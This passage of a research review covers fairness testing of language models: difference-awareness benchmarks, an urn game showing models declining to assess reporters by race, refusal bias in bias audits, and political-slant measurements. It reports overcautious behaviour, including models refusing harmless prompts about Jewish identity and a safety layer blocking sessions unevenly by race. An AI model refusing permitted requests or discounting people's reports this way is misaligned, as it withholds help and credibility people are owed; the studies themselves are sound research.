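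Gemini's pictures hide what was unjust about the societies they depict. Nazi Germany wrote a racial hierarchy into its laws, and the men who drafted the US Constitution were all white and let slavery continue. By showing people of different races in these roles, the pictures falsely imply that all races took part in running both societies on equal terms. Conservatives who wanted accurate history and critics who wanted the exclusion acknowledged could both object for this reason. A 2025 US order on government purchases of AI cites images of this kind.

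Gemini wrongly treated all groups as interchangeable, but it had not overlooked race in Sun and colleagues' sense, because it was adding racial variety. Tech Brew's *Stanford researchers say AI models are often too racially color-blind* (2025) reports that Angelina Wang and her team saw the episode as an example of a wider problem, in which many of the measures developers use to make models fairer reward identical treatment even where a difference between groups matters.

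### Measuring difference awareness

*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for this problem. The paper defines difference awareness as a model's ability to treat groups differently when the context calls for it. The test has eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. The right answer distinguishes between two groups in half of each set and treats them alike in the other half.

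Four of the sets are *descriptive*, meaning that the answers depend on facts. They cover the religions of different countries, which groups are over-represented in which occupations, which religious minorities could reasonably claim asylum, and when US law permits employers to treat people differently, as when a synagogue insists on hiring a Jewish rabbi.

The other four are *normative*, meaning their answers depend on values. One covers which of two assumptions is more harmful, such as assuming that a Muslim is a terrorist or assuming that an atheist is. Another compares offensive remarks. The remaining two cover who should avoid wearing a Native American war bonnet to a costume contest and whether a group needs extra help to enter an occupation.

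The researchers calculated two scores, difference awareness and contextual awareness. Suppose a model correctly picks out the relevant group in 600 of the 1,000 questions that call for a distinction, and wrongly picks a group in 200 of the 1,000 that don't. Its difference awareness is 600/1,000 = 0.60. Its contextual awareness is the share of these 800 answers that are correct, or 600/(600 + 200) = 0.75. A model that always picked a group could do well on difference awareness, but its contextual awareness would suffer because it would be wrong on every question that doesn't call for a distinction. Random guessing scores about a third on both.

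Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o scored between 0.95 and 1 on older fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new one. More capable models had better contextual awareness but not better difference awareness.

The researchers then tried four standard debiasing prompts, such as an instruction to give an unbiased answer that does not rely on stereotypes. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case, with the questions about asylum the exception. It fell most on the normative questions, but the prompts also made some factual answers wrong. For example, a model's correct answer that women were over-represented in an occupation would change to an answer that neither sex was.

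Two of Wang and colleagues' best-known examples also came from conversations in which the user had told the chatbot not to rely on stereotypes. Gemini suggested Benedict Cumberbatch for the role of the last emperor of China, and Claude wrongly said that the US military's basic fitness standards were the same for men and women. The chatbots misapplied the instruction, but ordinary users who left it out might have received better answers.

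### When the right answer is in dispute

A wrong answer to one of the descriptive questions is a factual error. If a model denies that a group is under-represented in an occupation when official statistics show that it is, the model fails to acknowledge a disparity, and its answer is wrong under any theory of justice.

The questions about help at work are harder to grade because, although the disparities are documented, how to remedy them is a moral and political choice. According to the answer key, Black Americans should get extra career services to become property appraisers, but no group needs them to become childcare workers. Under the key's rule, a group needs help if an occupation pays more than 1.25 times the median wage and the group's share of it is less than three-quarters of its share of the whole workforce. Someone who believes that race should never decide who gets career help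 would answer "neither group" both times and score zero for difference awareness on this set.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the set assumes affirmative action is necessary to correct past discrimination in employment, but they argue that people who disagree can still use the results to learn how a model behaves. That is reasonable as long as nobody combines these scores with the factual ones, which they also advise against.

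### Newer models

In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the normative questions in October with more recent models. The table shows difference awareness before and after an instruction to make sure the answer was unbiased and free of stereotypes.

| Questions | GPT-5.6 Luna | Kimi K2.6 | GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful assumptions | 17% → 0% | 42% → 7% | 38% → 39% |
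| Offensive remarks | 27% → 9% | 50% → 26% | 13% → 51% |
| Help at work | 77% → 5% | 29% → 20% | 12% → 5% |
| Cultural appropriation | 40% → 2% | 63% → 24% | 56% → 28% |

Most scores still fell, though GLM-5.1 improved greatly on offensive remarks. GPT-5.6 Luna's score on help at work fell, but its overall accuracy suggests that its judgement did not get worse. Before the instruction, the model usually chose a group, so it was right on only about 44 per cent of the questions where neither group needed help. After the instruction, it almost never chose a group and was right on practically all of those questions.

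Zhang and colleagues argue that models do have difference awareness but replace a hard question with an easier rule, which is to treat everyone the same. Their remedy is a two-step prompt that has the model judge whether group membership matters in the situation before it answers. This produced the best difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set. For GPT-5.6 Luna on help at work, it raised the score to 90 per cent. But in the first step the model judged that group membership mattered in 97 per cent of the questions, when it should have been half, and its accuracy on the equal-treatment questions fell to about 14 per cent. When the researchers supplied the correct judgement themselves, the model got 86 per cent of all the questions in that set right, so its main difficulty was recognising when group membership matters.

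The scores also depend heavily on the prompt. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) reports that Gemma 2 9B's difference awareness score on help at work ranged from 0.02 to 0.83 across 22 versions of the prompt. A single score for a model therefore means little, but a drop after adding one instruction is still informative if the rest of the prompt stays the same.

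### Whether training is to blame

These results come from a debiasing prompt, not from training, so they don't show that alignment training makes models overlook race. Wang and colleagues found some evidence against that when they compared five models before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. Both scores improved. Part of the gain may only reflect that base models are bad at multiple-choice tests, but it doesn't fit a simple account in which more training makes models more likely to overlook race.

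In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that training can also make a model pay *too much* attention to race. They first trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 10,000 conversations that never mentioned people. They then used a common method of alignment training, in which another AI model, called a reward model, rates the answers. The prompts came in pairs that differed only in the person's race or sex, in cases where this should have made no difference.

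The model's answers became more helpful, but the differences within pairs grew. It added unrequested comments about race or sex and sometimes changed its advice. The reward model was partly responsible, since it gave the same answer a higher score when the prompt described a white person or a man. Demir and colleagues reduced the problem by comparing the scores of both answers under the same prompt, but did not eliminate it.

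Their training aimed at helpfulness, not removing prejudice, so their result does not contradict Sun and colleagues. It does support part of the case for disregarding race. Someone who asks for help with a spreadsheet should get the same help whatever their race, and a developer who trained a model to mention race more often could easily make that help less equal.

Demir and colleagues sorted their pairs into those where race or sex should not affect the answer, those where it should, and those where either kind of answer is acceptable. Applying their method only where race and sex were irrelevant did not harm the answers that needed to take them into account. A developer can therefore train a model to treat people equally without training it to ignore race and sex where they matter, provided somebody decides which questions belong in which group. The researchers consider those decisions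 contestable and plan to release the prompts without the scoring rubrics, to avoid presenting their own judgements as the truth.

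## An experiment on whose reports a model disregards

A developer who doesn't want race to affect how a model judges people may end up with a model that declines to judge some of them at all. This matters because much of the evidence of discrimination consists of people's own reports, such as a tenant's account of what a landlord said. If a model disregards reports from one group more often than others, it will underestimate the discrimination that group faces, even if it never writes anything hostile about them.

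In *Testimonial Injustice*, the philosopher Miranda Fricker (2007) explains why it is wrong to discount people's word in this way. A speaker suffers testimonial injustice when prejudice leads a hearer to give her less credibility than she deserves. In the central case, the prejudice is about the speaker's social identity, such as her race or class. Fricker's main example is Tom Robinson in the novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, a Black man on trial for rape in Alabama in 1935. His lawyer proves that the attacker led with his left fist, and Robinson's left arm is disabled, but the all-white jury convicts him. Fricker thinks the jurors sincerely believe he is guilty, because their prejudice affects their judgement of whether he is telling the truth. She holds that hearers have a duty to give a speaker as much credibility as the evidence of his truthfulness supports.

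Some failures to do this are innocent. In another of Fricker's examples, a philosopher discounts a man's opinion about ethics because his university lists him under medical sciences, though he is an ethicist who works there. Fricker doesn't count her mistake as testimonial injustice because prejudice didn't cause it.

*Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (2024) argued that generative AI amplifies testimonial injustice because models tend to reproduce the voices of people who are well represented online and leave out the rest. This claim is about what models learn from their training text. How much credibility a model gives a particular speaker is a separate question that is easier to test.

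### The two-urn game

In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, Christian Arnold, Ernesto Calvo and colleagues tested whose reports a model disregards, using a game that has an exact mathematical answer. Two urns hold different mixtures of coloured chips, and the model has to judge which urn is in play. It sees one chip. Another participant then reports the colour of a second chip, which the model can't see: "My chip this round came up red, for what it's worth." The participant also expresses some doubt about how much this shows. The model then states how reliable it considers the reporter, gives its reasons and says how likely each urn now is.

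The researchers kept the urns, chips and reports the same and changed only the description of the reporter, using 22 versions. One was "another participant". Four added an irrelevant trait, such as being left-handed, and nine added a single word for race, ethnicity or nationality, as in "a Black participant" or "a French participant". The other eight combined race (Black or white), gender (male or female) and role (professor or elementary-school pupil).

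They used six models, most of them at both low and high reasoning effort, which made ten configurations. Each configuration played 30 sessions with each description, for a total of 6,600. The OpenAI models also played 2,760 sessions in Spanish, with one extra description. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) presents the two it supplied as the cheaper members of a family, with Terra for everyday work and Luna as the fast, low-cost option. The researchers did not test Sol, the flagship. The other four models were Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. (Claude models also helped with the code and analysis.)

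### What a report is worth

Suppose one urn is 80 per cent red and the other 80 per cent blue, and each is equally likely to be the one in use. Let *p* be the share of the main colour, here 0.8. A red chip that the model sees directly is four times as likely to come from the mostly red urn. Statisticians often express such evidence as log-odds, the natural logarithm of this ratio, because the values for separate pieces of evidence can then be added. For this chip, the value is ln 4, or about 1.39.

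A report of a red chip is weaker evidence because the reporter may be wrong or lying. Let *q* be the probability that the report is true. A participant can report red either because the chip was red and the report is true, or because the chip was blue and the report is false:

P(report red | mostly red urn) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

P(report red | mostly blue urn) = (1 − p)q + p(1 − q)

The value of the report is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second. If *p* and *q* are both 0.8, the probabilities are 0.68 and 0.32, and its value is ln(0.68 / 0.32), or about 0.75, a little over half the value of a chip seen directly. Seeing the chip directly would raise the probability of the mostly red urn from 50 to 80 per cent, while the report alone would raise it to 68 per cent.

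If *q* is ½, both probabilities are ½ whatever the urns contain. Their ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the report provides no evidence. A known liar's report would be more useful, since the model could infer the opposite of whatever he said.

The researchers therefore say that a model *declines* to assess a reporter when it gives a reliability of exactly 0.5. Declining seems to be a separate decision rather than extreme distrust. If models only distrusted reporters to varying degrees, many answers would fall just above 0.5, but in every configuration at most 1.4 per cent fell between 0.5 and 0.6. In nine of the ten configurations, all except Haiku, the models then used the reliability they had stated to combine the evidence almost exactly as the formula requires.

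### The cost of declining

Luna at high effort showed the widest gap. It declined to assess 46 per cent of reporters described as Black and 9 per cent of those described as white. Among the reporters it did assess, it gave those described as Black an average reliability of 0.85 and those described as white 0.81, when the true figure was 0.8.

Each time the model declines, the reporter loses the difference between the trust she would otherwise have received and ½. The researchers estimate the average loss, which they call the deficit, by multiplying the decline rate π by the average trust *d* among assessed reporters minus ½:

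Δ = π × (d − ½)

For the Black-described reporters this is 0.46 × 0.35, or about 0.16, and for the white-described ones it is 0.09 × 0.31, or about 0.03. With unrounded figures, the paper gives 0.162 and 0.027, so the loss from declining was 0.135 greater for the Black-described reporters.

Subtracting the deficit from *d* gives the average trust over all sessions. This average is lower for Black-described reporters (0.69) than for white-described ones (0.78), even though Black-described reporters receive higher trust when the model assesses them.

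The other configurations vary a great deal. In this table, a positive gap means that Black-described reporters received more trust over all sessions.

| Configuration | Declined, Black / white | Trust when assessed, Black / white | Overall gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, low effort | 34% / 13% | 0.84 / 0.81 | −0.044 |
| Luna, high | 46% / 9% | 0.85 / 0.81 | −0.094 |
| Terra, low | 35% / 47% | 0.99 / 1.00 | +0.055 |
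| Terra, high | 30% / 33% | 1.00 / 1.00 | +0.017 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 76% / 73% | 0.93 / 0.93 | −0.014 |
| Sonnet 5, low | 15% / 13% | 0.79 / 0.77 | +0.013 |
| Sonnet 5, high | 39% / 29% | 0.78 / 0.76 | −0.018 |
| Opus 5, low | 0% / 0% | 0.92 / 0.89 | +0.033 |
| Opus 5, high | 0% / 0% | 0.91 / 0.86 | +0.050 |

Black-described reporters did worse overall in four of these nine configurations and better in five. Terra declined white-described reporters more often and always accepted reports from nearly everyone else. Opus never declined anyone. Haiku ignored most reporters who had any description, so race made little difference to its average, but it declined "a Black participant" more often than "a white participant" when the description contained nothing else. The results exclude Fable 5.1 because a safety layer blocked 54 per cent of its sessions before the model wrote anything, including 66 per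 cent of those with Black-described reporters and 41 per cent of those with white-described ones.

The strongest evidence of racial bias in declining therefore comes from Luna and from Fable's safety layer. The researchers attribute this bias to alignment training. Their theory is that a model can follow a rule against judging people by race by declining to judge them. The results fit this theory, but the researchers compared only finished models, all of which had undergone alignment training. Opus also shows that an aligned model need not behave this way.

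Models declined far more often when a reporter was described as left-handed, tall or late than when the reporter had no description, so race was not the only detail that prompted them to decline. A model may treat a pointless detail as a sign that the question is a trap. Of the single words for race or nationality, Luna at high effort declined most often for "Indigenous", at 67 per cent.

The lack of a track record doesn't explain why Luna treated reporters differently, because it had no track record for the white-described reporters either. Many of the models' justifications mentioned this lack, and it could justify starting an unfamiliar reporter at 0.5, which is the average if every value of *q* from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. A cautious model could start everyone at 0.5 and a trusting one could start everyone at 0.8, but Luna used 0.5 or 0.8 depending on how the reporter was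 described.

### Wording, reasoning effort and warnings

The original prompt defined 0.5 as "no information", which may have encouraged the models to choose it. When the researchers removed that definition, fewer sessions ended in a decline, but the racial gap remained, at 27 per cent versus 3 per cent.

Luna's gap between reporters described as Black and those described as white grew from 21 points at low reasoning effort to 37 at high effort, although it declined about the same share of reporters overall. Sonnet declined more people of every description when it reasoned longer. Terra declined fewer, so more reasoning does not always make the problem worse.

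How often the models mentioned identity in their explanations depended on the word used to describe the reporter. In English, they mentioned it in 65 per cent of the sessions in which they declined a "Black" reporter. In Spanish, they never mentioned it when declining a reporter described as *negro*, the ordinary translation, but did so in 70 per cent of declines when the word was *afrodescendiente*. The researchers conclude that training has taught the models to treat certain words as sensitive, rather than the category those words name.

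That conclusion needs some caution, since what the models wrote is a poor guide to why they declined. Luna declined most "Indigenous" reporters, for example, but mentioned identity in only 3 per cent of those cases. The researchers also found that models gave the same justification for very different numbers. Luna wrote that it would not adjust a Black professor's reliability for his race, gender or profession, and gave him 0.5. Opus wrote that it had no track record for a white participant, and gave 0.9.

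When the model named race and then declined, it had plainly recognised the subject, so getting a model to notice race would not solve this problem. The aligned Llama model, by contrast, tended to represent "black" as a colour.

The researchers also tried two instructions that a worried developer might add. With one, they told Luna, at low effort, that the participants' reports "are not always accurate". Trusting everyone a little less would have been sensible, and average trust among the reporters Luna assessed did fall from 0.83 to 0.77. But the share it declined to assess also rose, from 34 to 72 per cent for Black-described reporters and from 13 to 37 per cent for white-described ones. With the other instruction, they told Luna to treat the description as irrelevant and assess the reporter as it would anyone else. Luna then declined to assess between 63 and 93 per cent of each group, including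 reporters with no description.

### Twelve rounds with feedback

Changing the game worked better than changing the instructions. In a longer version, the same reporter made twelve reports, and the program running the game scored the model's stated reliability each time:

score = 1 − (stated reliability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the report was true and 0 if it was false. An answer of 0.8 scores 0.96 for a true report and 0.36 for a false one. If the reporter is truthful 80 per cent of the time, always answering 0.8 averages 0.84, the highest expected score for a constant answer. An answer of 0.5 always scores 0.75.

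Scoring alone made Luna worse. When it was never told whether a report was true, it declined 97 to 100 per cent of reporters in the first round at low effort and stayed at 0.5 for all twelve. Sonnet and Terra also declined most reporters. Haiku declined fewer than before, and Opus did not change.

When the program revealed the hidden chip after every round, Luna's average trust rose from 0.51 to 0.76, and the difference in trust between reporters described as Black and those described as white, with identical records, was close to zero in every round. Luna's updates followed Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates reliability as the number of true reports plus one, divided by the total number of reports plus two. A reporter who told the truth in 9 of the first 11 rounds would get an estimate of 10/13, or about 0.77, whether described as Black or white.

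The researchers repeated the experiment with Terra, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. By the last four rounds, the racial gap in trust was below 0.02 in four of the five configurations according to the paper's abstract, and in all five according to its main text. Luna, Terra and Sonnet began by distrusting almost everyone. Opus began by trusting everyone, though it trusted the Black-described reporter a little more than the white-described one, and it lowered its trust as false reports came in.

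The researchers acknowledge that this remedy is limited because someone must find out whether each report was true and tell the model. A company could send an engineer to check reports of broken machinery. But a woman who says her manager passed her over because of her race makes that report once, and the manager will probably deny it. Nobody can then show the model proof comparable to the hidden chip. If an employer's investigators rarely believe such complaints, training the model on their findings would teach it their prejudice.

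### Why bias audits miss this

An audit that compares average trust can miss the effect. Luna at high effort declined to assess the Black male professor 27 per cent of the time and the white one 10 per cent, but gave both an average reliability of 0.77, because it rated the Black professor higher when it did assess him. Auditors who looked only at assessed reporters would conclude that Luna slightly favours Black people. They have to count declines separately for each group to find the problem.

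In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) examined the common practice of removing refusals before scoring a chatbot's responses for bias. They applied seven scoring tools, three based on word lists and four on AI judges, to two sets of 360 responses from three models. All the refusals came from one model, which refused North Korean prompts 2.15 times as often as American ones in one set and 1.76 times as often in the other. None of the seven tools identified this disparity. Putting the refusals back did not solve the problem, because one word-list tool scored a refusal as free of bias, which made the gap between nationalities appear smaller.

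Unequal refusals can protect people as well as silence them. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (Khorramrouz and Levy, 2025) found that models refused requests for hateful material targeting Mexicans or transgender people more often than requests targeting Canadians or men.

Refusing harmless statements is harder to defend. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 models whose weights anyone can download. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16 per cent of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 12 per cent that mentioned Latinos. In one example, the speaker said only that Judaism was their heritage and that they were proud to be Jewish. Llama-3-8B replied that it could not provide a response that might seem discriminatory. Both Llama models are small and older, and others in the study, such as Qwen-2.5-7B, rarely refused harmless prompts.

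Some testimony may never reach a model because developers filter offensive material out of web text before training, and many also use separate programs called guardrails to screen a finished model's inputs and outputs. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran four filters and three guardrails on sentences from the web. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, Meta's Llama Guard flagged 38 per cent of those mentioning transgender people and 22 per cent of those mentioning cisgender people. The guardrails' results tended to match those of a simple list of sexual words, which ignores context. Such a list could remove a woman's account of being harassed because of the words she quotes.

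Two linguistics students read a sample of 500 sentences and would have kept 91 per cent of those the guardrails flagged. That figure probably exaggerates the error rate because the researchers chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed. Two students are also a small panel, and their agreement beyond chance was only moderate.

### From urns to reports of discrimination

Luna's declines are not clearly a case of testimonial injustice by Fricker's definition. They produce a credibility deficit and breach the duty to match credibility to the evidence, but Fricker also requires prejudice. A model that rates Black reporters as slightly more honest whenever it assesses them doesn't appear to treat them as liars, and it is doubtful that a language model can be prejudiced the way jurors can. Someone could reply that the fault lies with a developer who knows about the pattern and leaves it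 in place, but the reporter's information is lost in either case.

The game's results are also hard to apply to real testimony. Whether a speaker is Black has no bearing on whether a chip is red, so the correct response in the game is to ignore the description of the speaker. In a report of discrimination, the speaker's race can be part of the evidence. For example, a Black tenant who says a flat became unavailable when the landlord saw her is describing something a white tenant might never encounter. A model that learned to ignore descriptions of speakers would judge her report badly, even though it would do well in the game.

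Real complaints also come with details that a model can use. The tenant might have a text message from that morning offering her a viewing. Luna received only a hedged sentence from a stranger, and a model given more information might decline less often.

In the game, the reporter is a third party. When a chatbot's own user reports discrimination, sycophancy pushes the model towards agreeing with her, so it may be more likely to believe too much than too little. The game more closely resembles a case where a personnel department pastes in complaints from several employees and asks which ones to investigate. Some complaints would carry an explicit label, such as "a Black employee", but in others the model would have to infer the person's identity from the writing. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, found that signs of identity in users'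 queries changed models' medical advice and the salaries they recommended.

In other experiments, some models favoured women or marginalised speakers. *Unequal Verdicts* (2026) had six models judge whether statements were true, varying only the speaker's gender, a task closer to judging testimony than the urn game is. Depending on the model and the comparison, between 6 and 24 per cent of verdicts changed. The clearest consistent bias was a small one against men, in Gemma-3 12B and Llama-3.1 8B. In *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026), models refused jokes from speakers in privileged groups up to 67.5 per cent more often than the same jokes from marginalised speakers. In *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, models' verdicts on real quarrels also shifted in women's favour. The urn study is good evidence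 that at least one widely available model disregarded identical information at very different rates because of a word in the prompt, but these other results make it poor evidence that models in general disbelieve disadvantaged people.

A more realistic experiment would use complaints instead of chips. Researchers could take 50 workplace complaints whose outcomes are known, some about race and others about unpaid overtime, and vary only the description of the employee. They would record whether the model assessed each complaint, how credible it found the complaint and whether it recommended an investigation. If the model disregarded Black employees' complaints about overtime as well as those about race, the description of the speaker would be the likely cause. If it disregarded only complaints about race, regardless of who made them, it would be avoiding the subject.

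## Tests of political slant and of preference for existing policy

Most of the experiments on attribution, word association and testimony tested whether models overlook or discount injustice. Many conservatives object, conversely, that chatbots argue for the left. Journalists, academics and AI developers have tried to measure this slant, and their results depend heavily on how they define it.

### The Washington Post's test

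In June 2026 the Washington Post asked six chatbots political questions taken from a 2025 study by Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford. The Post sorted the answers by whether they contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports how often each model gave only left-leaning arguments.

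| Model | Only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab's Arya | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Gemini and Claude gave both sides in all their other answers. In one answer, GPT-5.5 gave only right-leaning arguments. Grok, which Elon Musk promotes as an alternative to "woke" AI, did so more often than any other model, for example on transgender rights, but it still leaned left more often than right. Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab says it built on conservative principles, also leaned left more often than right.

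Small differences between these scores mean little. The original study had 30 questions, and if the Post asked each model all of them once, Claude's 43 per cent and Grok's 40 per cent differ by a single answer, 13 against 12.

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked Americans how slanted AI models' answers seemed. They gave 30 questions to 24 models from eight companies, and raters compared the models head to head (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). In total, 10,007 people made 180,126 evaluations (Polarization Research Lab, 2025, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*). On 18 of the 30 questions, raters saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a stronger slant, but Democrats also saw one in the models of seven of the eight companies.

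Models differed a great deal in that study too. According to Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, raters thought OpenAI's o3 favoured the Democrats on 27 topics and neither party on three. They thought Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured neither party on 21 topics, the Democrats on six and the Republicans on three.

DeepSeek's results show how much the method matters. In the 2025 study, raters placed its models so close to neutral that the difference could have been chance, but in the Post's test its newer model gave only left-leaning arguments 70 per cent of the time. The model may have changed, though a calmly worded answer can also give only one side's arguments without striking readers as slanted.

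Several topics in these tests concern inequality, including school vouchers, defunding the police, taxes on the wealthy and single-payer health care. GPT-5.5 supported the last two in the Post's test. The questions are about what the government should do, so the answers are remedy claims. A chatbot can argue for taxing the rich without explaining why some people are poor, so its score for left-leaning answers is not evidence of whether it gives structural explanations of inequality.

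The Decoder objects that the right-leaning position on some topics conflicts with scientific consensus or human rights, so a chatbot would have to play down facts or basic rights to give both sides. That may be true of some questions, but not of the death penalty, where people can agree on the basic facts and still disagree about which values matter most. In Westwood's study, an Alibaba model's answer was that abolition "promotes fairness", with no mention of victims' families or deterrence, and raters reasonably saw it as left-leaning.

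### The developers' own tests

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts, covering 100 topics in five versions each. On border policy, the neutral version asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. The most liberal version complains of "racist border militarization", and the most conservative one says that the country "is being invaded". A model, GPT-5 thinking, grades each reply from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more bias. It looks for five faults:

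- dismissing the user's political viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side where several legitimate viewpoints exist
- refusing to discuss politics without a valid reason

OpenAI's older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower. Even the sample answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero. The models did well on neutral prompts and worse on emotional ones. Strongly worded liberal prompts affected them more than strongly worded conservative ones.

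The therapist's angriest message resembled one of those liberal prompts. ChatGPT replied that people should be furious about sexism and racism, and the grader would probably mark that reply down for amplifying her stance. The test doesn't require a chatbot to avoid the subject, because a calm explanation of why medical schools neglect menopause would not amplify her stance.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias. Most people don't ask ChatGPT about politics, so the rate could be much higher in replies to those who do. If 2 per cent of replies were political (an invented figure), up to 0.5 per cent of those political replies could be biased under the same estimate.

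MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative group, rejected OpenAI's suggestion that bias appears mainly in response to emotional prompts. It said neutral prompts had also produced biased replies, such as one asking whether Republicans or Democrats were more responsible for that year's government shutdown. That prompt was calmly worded but demanded a one-word answer, which left the model little room to be balanced. The group's broader point is fair, since OpenAI wrote the definition, prompts and sample answers, and used its own model as the grader.

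Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair made similar requests from opposing political sides, such as one for an essay defending Democratic health policy and one for an essay defending Republican health policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether both replies were equally detailed, engaged and well supported. It also recorded how often models acknowledged opposing views and how often they refused.

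| Model | Even-handed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

When GPT-5 graded a sample of the pairs, it agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 about even-handedness 92 per cent of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85 per cent of the time. The comparison between companies is less reliable because Anthropic ran Claude with its usual system prompt, which asks for even-handedness, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Gemini scored highest even without a system prompt.

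Anthropic's results are consistent with the Post's, even setting aside that the Post's test included newer models. A model that writes equally good essays for either side on request is even-handed by Anthropic's measure. If the same model argues only for abolition when asked whether to keep the death penalty, the Post's test would count it as left-leaning.

Both companies' scores are now a year old and come from models the companies have since replaced. Anthropic has published political bias assessments of its new models since February 2025, but scores from different versions of a test are hard to compare.

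### When an accurate answer counts as slanted

Hall points out in *AI's Political Architecture* that the Trump administration wants AI to be free from ideological bias but has not said how to measure that bias. It is hardest to measure on questions about the causes of inequality.

If a user asks why Black families in the United States own less wealth than white families, a chatbot might answer that one reason is that lenders and federal housing agencies denied many Black families mortgages for decades. A historian would consider this answer correct, but a test of political slant might score it as left-wing because people on the left give this explanation more often.

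In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, researchers gave GPT-4.1 extra training on small sets of questions and answers, then had an AI judge score how far the model's answers on other topics had moved left or right. In one set, 50 answers to workplace questions reframe individual concerns in structural terms and focus on the affected employee's perspective. The researchers place this set on the left-right axis, although they chose factually defensible answers.

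Their results suggest that models themselves associate explanations of inequality with political sides. After training on 200 answers about economics that favoured free markets and low public spending, the model was more likely to take right-wing positions on other subjects, such as criminal justice. When the researchers asked it what it thought about Black people, it replied that the remaining gaps come mostly from people's skills and preferences, not from present-day discrimination. A developer who tries to move a model's views on tax towards the centre could therefore unintentionally change how it explains racial disparities.

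Other measures have similar problems. Rozado compares AI-generated text with the partisan terms that members of the US Congress use, so a phrase that Democrats prefer counts as left-leaning whether the sentence containing it is true or false. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models classifying news articles often labelled neutral ones left-leaning. An AI judge with the same bias would overstate how left-leaning the answers it grades are.

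Some tests combine different faults, such as inaccuracy and slant, in one figure. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that four leading chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90 per cent of the time. Nearly 36 per cent of the answers contained a factual error. If those were the only accuracy failures, more than half of the answers failed only on bias or sourcing.

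But a slant test can be useful even when every sentence it counts is true. A reply about the wealth gap could mention only the causes that one party likes to discuss and omit others that are equally well supported. A fact-checker would find no errors, but the reader would get a distorted picture. A good test has to detect this selectivity without penalising a model for reporting the evidence.

### A test that separates accuracy from slant

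Researchers could do this by choosing claims that differ both in how well the evidence supports them and in which side likes them. For example:

| | The left tends to like it | The right tends to like it |
|---|---|---|
| Well supported | Federal agencies once refused to insure mortgages in many Black districts | Strict rent control tends to reduce the supply of rental housing |
| Poorly supported | The whole pay gap between American men and women is unequal pay for the same job | Most people on food stamps are adults who refuse to work |

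In an invented example, a model endorses 90 per cent of the well-supported claims that the left likes and 60 per cent of those that the right likes. It also endorses 30 per cent of the left's poorly supported claims and 10 per cent of the right's. On average, it endorses 75 per cent of the well-supported claims and 20 per cent of the poorly supported ones, so it responds strongly to evidence. But it also endorses 60 per cent of the left's claims and 35 per cent of the right's, a slant of 25 points that a model following only the evidence would not have. If the test included only claims like the one about mortgages, an accurate model and a partisan one could get the same score.

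The claim about rent control is a structural explanation, because it attributes a housing shortage to a law. Conservatives also blame zoning and licensing rules for keeping poor people out of homes and jobs. Tests that included such claims would show whether a model agrees with structural explanations in general or only with those the left favours.

Endorsing a claim is easier than volunteering it, so the researchers should also ask open questions and record which well-supported causes the model mentions. A politically mixed panel would have to agree on the evidence before seeing any replies. For some questions, such as how much of the wealth gap comes from past lending, the panel could accept a range of answers and mark only replies outside it as wrong.

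Evidence alone cannot settle claims about what is morally right or which remedies to adopt. For these claims, the panel could instead check whether the model presents each side's case in terms that side's supporters would accept. Anthropic gives Claude a similar goal.

The wording of a question can also change a model's answer. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested ten models with political questions whose assumptions favoured one side or the other. Switching the assumption moved Mistral Large's stance by an average of 2.21 points on a five-point scale when it answered in its own words, and by 0.59 points in a multiple-choice version. A test that asks only "Why does systemic racism persist?" may measure agreement with the question's assumption more than the model's own slant, so each loaded question should have a counterpart from the other side.

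### Existing policies and new ones

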